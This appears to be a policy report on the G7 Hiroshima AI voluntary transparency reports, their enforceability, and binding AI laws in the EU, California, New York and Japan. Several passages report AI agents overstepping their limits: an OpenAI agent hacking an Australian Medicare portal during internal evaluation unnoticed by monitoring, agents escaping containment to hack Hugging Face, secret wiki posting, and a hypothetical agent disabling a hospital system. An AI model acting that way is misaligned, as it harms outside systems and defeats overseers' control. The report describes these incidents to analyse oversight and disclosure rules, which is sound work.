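A customer has the simplest remedy if it acts before signing a contract. Bogen and colleagues point out that the reports can help business customers clarify contractual expectations. A hospital could attach a developer's report to the contract, have the developer warrant that the report is accurate, and require notice if the practices change. If the developer then dropped the outside red teaming it had reported, the hospital could claim damages or end the contract, depending on the terms.

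Without such a clause, the report may have little legal effect. Many commercial contracts state that they contain the whole agreement, which tends to exclude anything the supplier wrote elsewhere. A small customer that accepts a large developer's standard terms online has no real chance to negotiate.

Governments have more bargaining power and, in the United States, a stronger law. A supplier that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid by the federal government can owe three times the loss under the False Claims Act. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024 to settle allegations that it had not met cybersecurity requirements in 15 federal contracts and subcontracts. Private individuals can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, which gives an employee who knows the truth some reason to come forward. But this works only if the buyer has made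 the reported practice a condition of the contract.

#### National Contact Points

The OECD has a complaints system under its guidelines for multinational enterprises, but not under the Hiroshima framework. Each of the more than 50 governments that follow those guidelines must run a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the guidelines and handles complaints. This duty comes from an OECD Decision, which is binding, unlike the AI principles.

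A union, a charity or a person harmed by a company can complain to the office. The office first decides whether the issue is worth examining further, then offers mediation, and finally publishes a statement, which may contain recommendations. The office cannot fine anyone or award damages, and the company can refuse to take part. Some governments impose consequences for refusing. In 2015, for example, Canada stopped giving trade support abroad to the mining company China Gold International Resources.

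The guidelines cover deceptive omissions as well as false statements, so a complainant could challenge a report that was accurate but badly incomplete. A complainant could also use the OECD's 2026 due diligence guidance for responsible AI, which describes how a careful company finds, reduces and tracks the harms connected with its systems, and compare it with what the developer reported and what it did. However, the guidance adds no new duties, and a company that can show steady progress has a fairly good defence under its "standard of improvement".

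In the nearest precedent, about a decade ago, the campaign group Privacy International complained to the British contact point that Gamma International had supplied spyware for use against activists from Bahrain. The contact point could not confirm the sale, but it criticised the company for lacking a human rights policy and adequate due diligence. A complaint about an AI developer could end similarly, with a finding about the company's procedures even if nobody outside the company could establish what its model had done.

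### How careful wording weakens a claim

All four routes require someone to compare a company's statement with the facts, which is hard to do when the statement is vague. American courts also distinguish statements of fact from aspirations. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive left in 2010 after breaking the company's ethics rules, shareholders argued that its published code of ethics had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because such a code is "inherently aspirational".

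OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has examples of firm and soft wording.

| What OpenAI reported | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| An independent outside audit reviews its security measures at least once a year | A year without an audit |
| It "typically" publishes system cards for significant new releases | A pattern of missing cards; one would not be enough |
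| It shares information about AI incidents "when appropriate" | Very little, because OpenAI decides what is appropriate |
| It makes regulatory disclosures "where required" | A breach of some other law |

A company can have honest reasons for vague wording. It cannot know in advance which incidents it will face, and publishing a security flaw immediately could help attackers. But the legal position also discourages detail. Regulators and investors can hold a developer to the exact procedures it reports, while a rival that writes "as appropriate" takes almost no legal risk. The more effectively outsiders can hold companies to their reports, the more company lawyers will want to remove the details that make those reports useful.

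### The Medicare case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates given in documents later tabled in parliament.

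| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal agent, asked to research medical spending, hacks the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after a retrospective review of its agents' training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public |
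| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, notice the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

The notice came 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI documented it. During that time, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it. The known harm was small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote that it should have handled its response better.

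Some of the delay was on the Australian side, where the prime minister's office and the national cyber security co-ordinator heard of the email nine days after it was sent. The official inquiry by the prime minister's department, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's own procedures suited malicious attacks better than an incident of this kind.

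#### What the code and OpenAI's report said

Staying silent about an incident for three months is hard to reconcile with the purpose of Action 4 of the Hiroshima code, which covers sharing incident information. But the G7 asked developers only to "work towards" such sharing and set no deadline, so the text does not support calling the delay a breach.

Action 1 is at least as relevant. Under it, developers should test their systems in secure environments, though the G7 did not define "secure". This agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, reached a foreign government's server during internal training and evaluation. Action 2, on monitoring systems after release, does not clearly apply, because OpenAI had not released the agent.

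When the agent entered the portal, OpenAI's latest Hiroshima report was from April 2025 and was 14 months old. It is hard to show that the company departed from the report's answers on incidents. OpenAI wrote that it shares information about vulnerabilities through "coordinated disclosure practices", which normally means telling a system's owner about a flaw privately. An email to the agency's security inbox fits that description, although it came late. The answers also include the words "where required", but no Australian law seems to have set a deadline that would have made them apply.

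OpenAI also reported that it evaluates advanced agents in real time through "unified monitoring pipelines that track and enforce safe behavior". Nobody stopped the agent in June, and OpenAI found the incident in a later review. A critic could say this conduct did not match the report. OpenAI could answer that the surrounding text is about security for models in use, or that monitoring can exist and still miss something. The OECD would need internal records to decide who is right.

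#### What the framework could have required

After the incident became public, the OECD could have asked OpenAI for an additional submission, for example on how the company decides whom to notify and how fast. It could also have asked for internal evidence, which it would not have published. If OpenAI had failed to reply in time, the OECD could have removed it from the Brand page. There is no public sign that the OECD made either request, though it published OpenAI's next regular report on 2 October.

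The OECD could not have made OpenAI notify Services Australia by a deadline, inspected the agent's logs, or ordered changes to its tests. Yearly reporting is also too slow for warnings. Even if OpenAI had been completely frank in its report, the agency would have received it too late to protect the server.

The German wiki incident raises the separate problem of what counts as an incident. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company kept quiet about the posts for weeks. OpenAI said it had treated them as misalignment, like other cases it had already shared, and not as a security incident. It also said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such events.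 Unless the term were defined, a duty to report "incidents" would let the developer decide whether a case like this one counts.

Australia has decided to use law, and its government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it rapidly of incidents. The government is also considering an offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The review also recommended exploring protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, which would reduce their incentive to write and say as little as possible.

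### Proposed remedies

#### Disclosing independent audits

The smallest change would be for companies to give details of any independent audits, as Bogen and colleagues recommend. OpenAI's answer on security, for example, mentions yearly outside audits but does not name the auditor or describe any findings. If it gave the auditor's name and the date of the audit, a customer could ask for the report, and the auditor's own reputation would be at stake.

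Disclosing an existing audit takes little effort and makes it easier to spot answers that were not audited. But disclosure does not make anyone commission an audit, and an audit covers only its agreed scope. Services Australia could not have learned from a clean audit of access controls how long OpenAI might wait before sending a warning.

#### Spot checks

Under spot checks, the OECD would pick a few reports every year and have someone verify selected claims. If a company reports that a committee approves each release, for instance, the checker could ask for the minutes of the last three approvals. The OECD is already allowed to request non-public information, so it would mainly need to add a rule on what happens after a request.

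If the body doing the checks drew five of 35 reports at random each year, a company would have a one in seven chance of being checked in any year and about a 54% chance of being checked at least once in five years. The body might reasonably check large model developers more often, since a false claim from one of them affects more people.

Finding a body to check what companies report is the harder problem. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four qualities that a government body needs to receive sensitive safety information: secure handling, technical competence, the resources and authority to respond, and independence. The OECD Secretariat has no authority over companies. National AI safety institutes or accredited auditors would be better placed to do the checking, but the G7 would have to pay for them.

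#### Deposits returned for good faith

Each company could pay a deposit when it joins and get it back if it takes part in good faith. Keeping the deposit of a company that didn't would not require a new law, because the company would have agreed to these terms in a contract.

The deposit would have to be large to deter false reports. Suppose a company saves $1 million by skipping the outside testing it claims to do. If it has a one in seven chance of a spot check, and a check catches half of all false claims, it will lose the deposit about one time in 14. Leaving aside any damage to the company's reputation, the deposit would have to exceed $14 million for the expected loss to outweigh the savings. Few companies would join a voluntary scheme on those terms, and a ten-person firm could not afford to.

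A smaller deposit could work for duties that are easy to check, such as updating the report on time, answering the OECD's follow-up questions and notifying the owner of an affected system within a fixed number of days. OpenAI would have lost its deposit in September 2026 under a 14-day rule, without argument about what was "appropriate". The deposit's size could depend on revenue. Forfeited money should go to someone other than the OECD, which would otherwise profit from finding fault.

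Kolt and colleagues propose a non-financial incentive for reporting. Developers would report incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities to governments, independent experts and each other, and only those that contributed would receive what other developers shared. Large developers would have a reason to take part because a rival's near miss may reveal a weakness in their own models. Outsiders such as Services Australia would benefit less, since they would still depend on someone in the group to pass on warnings.

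## How do the voluntary reports relate to binding law?

Developers of the most powerful models now have legal duties on many of the subjects in the OECD questionnaire. The EU's and California's rules already apply, and New York's start on 1 January 2027. Japan, which launched the Hiroshima process, passed an AI law in 2025 that has no penalties. Filing a Hiroshima report does not satisfy any of these laws. The OECD writes in its disclaimer that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks".

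### The four laws

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents.

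These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, but the main delay was to the rules for high-risk AI systems, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

Providers can use a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) divides the code into a basic tier for all general-purpose models and a safety and security tier for those with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, as with the Hiroshima code, but the Act also binds providers that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, and those that sign only in part, such as xAI, which accepted only the safety chapter. Signing also doesn't prove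 compliance. Only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a legal presumption of conformity, and the European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for models.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and borrows much of the OECD's definition of an AI system. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large" one as a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The Hiroshima code has no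 comparable reporting on unreleased models.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended final version in March 2026. It uses the thresholds and much of the wording of California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)), and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also starts in 2027. A week after the portal opened, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

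Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025, and it was fully in force by September. Its main purpose is to promote AI. Businesses must co-operate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful cases, give advice and write guidelines in line with international norms. The Hiroshima code could therefore influence official guidance in Japan, but a company that ignored the guidance would face no fine under this law.

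| | Reporting framework | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Japan's AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Volunteers from eligible countries | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with more duties for systemic risk | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI |
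| What do they file? | A public questionnaire, yearly | Model documentation; under the Code's safety tier, also a safety framework and a report on each model | A public safety framework, a public report on each new model, and confidential summaries of internal risks | As in California, plus a statement of ownership | Nothing routinely |
| With whom? | OECD Secretariat | The Commission's AI Office, in some cases only on request | Their own websites and the Office of Emergency Services | Their own websites and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody |
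| Who checks? | The Secretariat, for form only | The AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models | The emergency office reviews incident reports; the attorney general enforces | The new office and the attorney general | The government can investigate and advise |
| How fast must they report incidents? | No deadline | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No deadline |
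| What is the maximum penalty? | Removal from the HAIP Brand page | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

The legal duties apply whether or not a developer files a voluntary report, and the two cover quite different groups. Most of the 44 organisations that have filed Hiroshima reports, such as the Korean school and the small consultancies, are far below California's thresholds. Meta has never filed a report, but its revenue is far above $500 million, so training a model with more than 10^26 operations makes it a large frontier developer under California's law.

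SB 53 requires frontier developers with lower revenue to publish basic facts about their models and report incidents, but its civil penalty applies only to large developers.

The laws also rely heavily on companies' own accounts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. (Two members of the writing group have since moved, one to Anthropic and the other to the state office that receives incident reports.) But SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A developer must disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in its assessments, but can answer that none were. The paper concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

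### One incident under three sets of rules

Suppose a large frontier developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that one of its agents escaped from a test and shut down the booking system of a hospital in Lyon for a day. The agent runs on a frontier model that the developer sells in Europe and the United States. No patient is harmed.

Under the voluntary framework, the company does not have to tell anyone. Its next report may be many months away. Even then, the questionnaire covers how a company monitors and responds to incidents in general, so the company could answer fully and accurately without mentioning the hospital.

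In the EU, a provider of a model with systemic risk must report a serious incident to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from when the provider learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
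- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A one-day outage is probably not irreversible, but an agent that breaks into a hospital's system has plausibly caused a serious cybersecurity breach. If so, a developer that signed the Code would have to file a first report by 6 March, send updates at least every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

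In California, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the incident. The California Legislature limited "critical safety incidents" to four kinds, and three require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

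If a patient had died because of the outage, the developer would have to tell California's emergency office within 15 days, by 16 March. If lives were still in imminent danger, it would have to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York, which defines critical safety incidents much as California does, gives developers 72 hours to report one, starting when they have good reason to believe it has occurred.

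California's narrow definition has already excluded one incident. OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the narrower version a mistake. SB 53 probably would not have covered the Medicare break-in either, since nobody was hurt and the known damage was small.

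Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September 2026 by ordering state agencies to draft recommendations on wider incident reporting and mandatory independent verification. The recommendations were due on 16 November, according to the forum post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

The public may learn little from these reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and its first annual summary, due from January 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated. New York's first summary is due a year later. There is good reason for this secrecy, since a report might describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. But neither kind of reporting guarantees the public an account of specific incidents, because regulators keep the accounts they receive confidential and the public Hiroshima reports can leave them all out.

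### What can a company reuse?

In discussions of reporting, interoperability mostly means that a company can use the same evidence under several sets of rules. It does not mean that one authority accepts a document the company filed with another.

In June 2026, the French group CeSIA compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the AI Act and its Code of Practice. The OECD published the results that September in an article by CeSIA staff, with a note that the views were the authors' own. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that EU rules cover. Of those questions, 58% align strongly or partly with those rules, which is about 46% of the whole questionnaire.

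CeSIA's percentages also show only how much of the questionnaire EU law covers, not how much of EU law the questionnaire covers. The second figure would probably be lower, because the questionnaire has no close equivalent to the detailed documentation the EU requires for each model.

A company can reuse work it has done for the Code, such as allocating responsibility for risk, when it completes the Hiroshima questionnaire. Commitment 8 of the Code requires a provider to define and allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the provider must describe this allocation in its safety framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Once it has done this, a company can answer question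 21 of the questionnaire, on who oversees AI risk, in a few minutes. Starting with question 21 leaves much more to do, because ticking "board of directors" does not establish who owns a particular risk or whether that person has any staff.

A developer can also reuse existing text for several other answers, taking its risk thresholds from its California framework and its account of outside testing from the report it published with a new model. Copying from legal documents into the voluntary report works better than the reverse, because the legal documents are more specific. Reuse helps OpenAI or Google far more than a small Japanese firm, which has no legal filing to copy from.

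Companies' own reports also suggest that EU law influences how they govern AI. Hersey (2025) writes in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that an OECD analysis of the 2025 reports found companies emphasising EU legislation as a source for their AI governance. The "Brussels effect" occurs when companies apply EU rules elsewhere because one global standard is simpler for them. The evidence for it here is only suggestive, since a company may cite a law without changing anything because of it.

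Some legal duties are beyond the reach of any voluntary report:

- **Timing.** In California, a developer must publish its report on a new model no later than the day it releases the model. A Hiroshima report is annual.
- **Recipient.** Incident reports and summaries of internal risks must go to a particular public office, and the OECD does not forward anything to it.
- **Content.** The EU has a set template for the summary of training data. In New York, a privately held large developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it.
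- **Conduct.** A large developer in California must follow its own safety framework. Describing the framework accurately to the OECD does not help if the company then ignores it.

California and New York both allow equivalent reporting to replace their own, but only under federal rules. California's emergency office may accept incident reporting under a federal law, regulation or guidance document if the requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. Even if the OECD introduced a 24-hour incident deadline, a report to the OECD would not meet the state requirement unless a federal text adopted the same standard or the state changed its law.

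### When a false report breaks the law

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially misleading statements about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they control those risks. The ban is not limited to documents published under the act, so it appears to cover the voluntary Hiroshima reports too. It is also easier to use than general consumer law, because the attorney general would not have to show that a misleading statement had influenced a customer.

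For example, a large frontier developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million if it falsely told the OECD that an outside laboratory had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons. Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks could report the false answer to the attorney general, and the law would protect them from retaliation.

This gives the company's attestation some legal weight that the OECD could not provide. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a false answer about watermarks or copyright would normally have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The penalty is also small for companies with billions in revenue.

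### Stepping stone or substitute?

Some researchers see voluntary reporting as preparation for law. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues compare AI disclosure with reporting on climate risk, which began when companies voluntarily published inconsistent information. In 2017, an international task force recommended a common format, and the reports that followed gave regulators shared terms and comparable data. International standards now include that format, and some countries make those standards mandatory. The researchers consider AI disclosure to be at the start of the same process.

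In the climate case, the best evidence of changed behaviour comes from mandatory reporting. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers, according to a study that Saeri and colleagues cite. This supports using voluntary reports to prepare for a mandate, but gives little reason to stop at voluntary reports.

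California is the clearest example of this path in AI. In SB 53, the California Legislature found that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. It therefore made such frameworks compulsory for large developers, using voluntary practice as a workable model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, supports this approach and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

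The EU could also build on voluntary practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading AI companies were already doing voluntarily. The precedents it identifies are mostly the companies' own safety policies, so they support this point for voluntary commitments in general but not for the Hiroshima reports. The EU had also proposed its AI Act two years before the G7 started the Hiroshima process.

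A related argument is that voluntary reports reach countries without a comparable law. Four Canadian organisations, including the model developer Cohere, have reported under version 2.0, although Canada's general AI bill died in 2025. Where such laws exist, supporters present the reports as an addition to them. The European Commission's *Why your organisation should learn about HAIP* calls the framework "a strategic complement to regulation". Companies can agree with this without opposing law. Paula Goldman of Salesforce, who complained about fragmented rules in an article for the OECD, wrote in the same article that governments need to play an active role in shaping AI.

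The opposing view is that voluntary schemes give governments a reason not to legislate. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* warns that AI ethics guidelines can suggest to legislators that self-governance makes specific laws unnecessary. Canada's experience partly fits this warning. In 2023, its government introduced a voluntary code for generative AI as a stopgap until Parliament passed the AI bill. The bill later died, but there is no good evidence that the code made anyone less willing to pass it.

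The United States is the more important test. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* that six months later, Congress had stalled on a federal law while states were passing more of their own. According to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November 2026 that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

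A US administration that opposes regulation gives up almost nothing by supporting the Hiroshima reports, and other governments may find it easier to agree with Washington on voluntary reporting than on any new duty. There is therefore a real danger that voluntary reporting will take the place of binding rules internationally. Still, the administration would probably oppose new laws even if the OECD had never published a report. The reports also did not stop California, New York or Illinois from legislating, even though most of the companies those states wanted to regulate were already filing them.

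A draft House bill shows more concretely how disclosure could displace stricter rules. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bipartisan proposal from June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The bill would make disclosure mandatory, so it would not replace law with voluntary reports. But if Congress adopted the draft unchanged, it could suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and developers' duties would then depend on how much the federal law required.

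## Does voluntary reporting change what companies do?

Nobody has yet shown that voluntary reporting changes what AI companies do. No published study seems to have compared a company's conduct before and after it filed a Hiroshima report. The available evidence is indirect and comes from other promises by AI companies and from older reporting schemes in other industries.

### Three effects that look the same in a report

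If a developer reports that it pays outsiders who find flaws in its models, the report alone doesn't show whether reporting prompted the scheme. The company may have run it for years, in which case reporting changed nothing. Or it may have set the scheme up because a manager noticed the gap while filling in the questionnaire, or because a customer saw the gap in last year's report and asked about it.

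| Effect | What would show it | Evidence from the Hiroshima reports |
|---|---|---|
| The company describes what it already does | Documents older than the report | Good: some companies mostly rearranged published material |
| The company improves because it has to describe itself | Internal records that date the new practice to the preparation of the report | Weak: interviewees spoke of better co-ordination between departments |
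| Outsiders press the company to improve | A change that follows a request from a customer, investor or official who had read the report | None published |

Even a change with a known date doesn't show that reporting caused it, because practices across the industry are changing anyway. Suppose 8 of 20 reporting companies paid for reports of flaws before they filed, and 14 did so a year later. If the number also rose from 5 to 10 among 20 similar companies that never filed, reporting could explain only about one of the six new payment schemes. A convincing study therefore needs a comparison group as well as data from before and after filing.

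### The White House commitments

The closest study of AI companies' conduct covers their promises to the Biden administration. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers, and looked for evidence of each in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

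The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%.

A low score shows that a company published little evidence of keeping a commitment, but it doesn't prove that the company broke it. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could protect its model weights well and still score zero for security if it published nothing about how. Model-weight security had the lowest average score of any commitment, but the paper gives that average as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and full marks in the chart of results. That one score moves the average across the 16 companies by six percentage points.

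High scores also require careful interpretation. The average for watermarking and provenance was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models could pass by default. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

On the individual indicators, companies most reliably did what they already had a commercial reason to do. All 16 had published their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capabilities help to sell a model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a suitable arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and only their red teaming covered every risk on the White House list.

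The 53% does not measure what the commitments achieved, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies as they were before July 2023 or any companies that had not signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined that September, and the researchers suspect that the earlier group's business practices fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report some months after making such promises, partly to show whether they have changed anything. The Hiroshima framework provides regular reports, but its questions are mostly about what a company does now, and a company does not have to state when or why a practice began.

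### What happened to the Seoul promises

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are a better test because they called for a published safety framework, which anyone can look for, and set a deadline. According to the law firm Freshfields, companies agreed to release the details of their risk thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies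 for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the companies without a published framework included all three Chinese signatories.

The timing suggests that the promise had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, but the other nine companies had not. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere published theirs in the days around the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, and xAI's first draft is dated 10 February. The EU was drafting its Code of Practice at the time, so the companies may have been responding to expected regulation too.

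The pressure faded once the deadline had passed. The total was still 12 in September 2026.

#### What the frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Cohere lowest at 8% and Anthropic highest at 34%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, which was central to what they had promised in Seoul. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. The study covers only what the companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its framework describes.

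Companies can also change these documents. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. The share falls to 48% if 173 new commitments are included, although a new commitment does not necessarily make up for a weakened one.

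Companies often did not make these changes clear to readers. Zhu scored eight revisions that came with the company's own account of them, and in these the companies did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. For about half of those, the company mentioned the general type of commitment but not how it had changed. Companies left weakened commitments unidentified more often than strengthened ones (70% against 52%). For example, Google DeepMind revised a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old threshold was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024, while the new one was only acceleration "from historical rates". In its announcement, the company described its capability levels as "sharpened".

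These percentages are approximate. Claude models, made by one of the companies under study, did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Recoding a sample with two other Claude models gave somewhat smaller effects in the same direction.

This matters for the Hiroshima reports because many companies answer questions about thresholds by linking to these frameworks. A company can publish a strong policy, report it accurately to the OECD, weaken it, and then report the new version just as accurately. The OECD does not ask companies to list what has changed since their last report, so a reader would have to compare the old and new policies line by line to find the changes.

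The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the effectiveness of the frameworks uncertain because most of them are recent, little information is public, and no standard external audit exists.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader than these studies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the Summer 2026 edition in July. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Not every expert graded every area, and each could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each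 area, then averaged the area grades.

| Company | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Hiroshima report by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | No |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D- | 0.88 | Not eligible |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Not eligible |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Not eligible |
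| Mistral AI | F | 0.33 | No |

(The institute also gives OpenAI's grade as C+ elsewhere in the same document.)

The three companies that reported have the three best scores, but the table does not show that reporting makes companies safer. Filing a Hiroshima report is itself one of the 37 indicators, so part of the link is automatic. A company with a large safety team and many published policies is also likely to find reporting easier and to get better grades, whether or not the report changes anything.

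The changes since the previous edition, from winter 2025, provide no support either. The grades of Anthropic and Google DeepMind stayed the same, and OpenAI's fell. Meta, which has never filed a report, was the only company whose grade rose. This doesn't prove that reporting has no effect, because the three reporters had filed their first reports before the winter edition.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Three of these companies had filed Hiroshima reports, but reporting did not prevent the changes. The framework is not designed to prevent them, because companies report what their policies are but remain free to set them.

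The Index has limits as a measure of conduct, and its grades are best read as informed opinions about published evidence. The institute cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it left out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own aims. A company can earn credit for answering the institute's survey, or for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025.

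#### Can outside scoring change companies?

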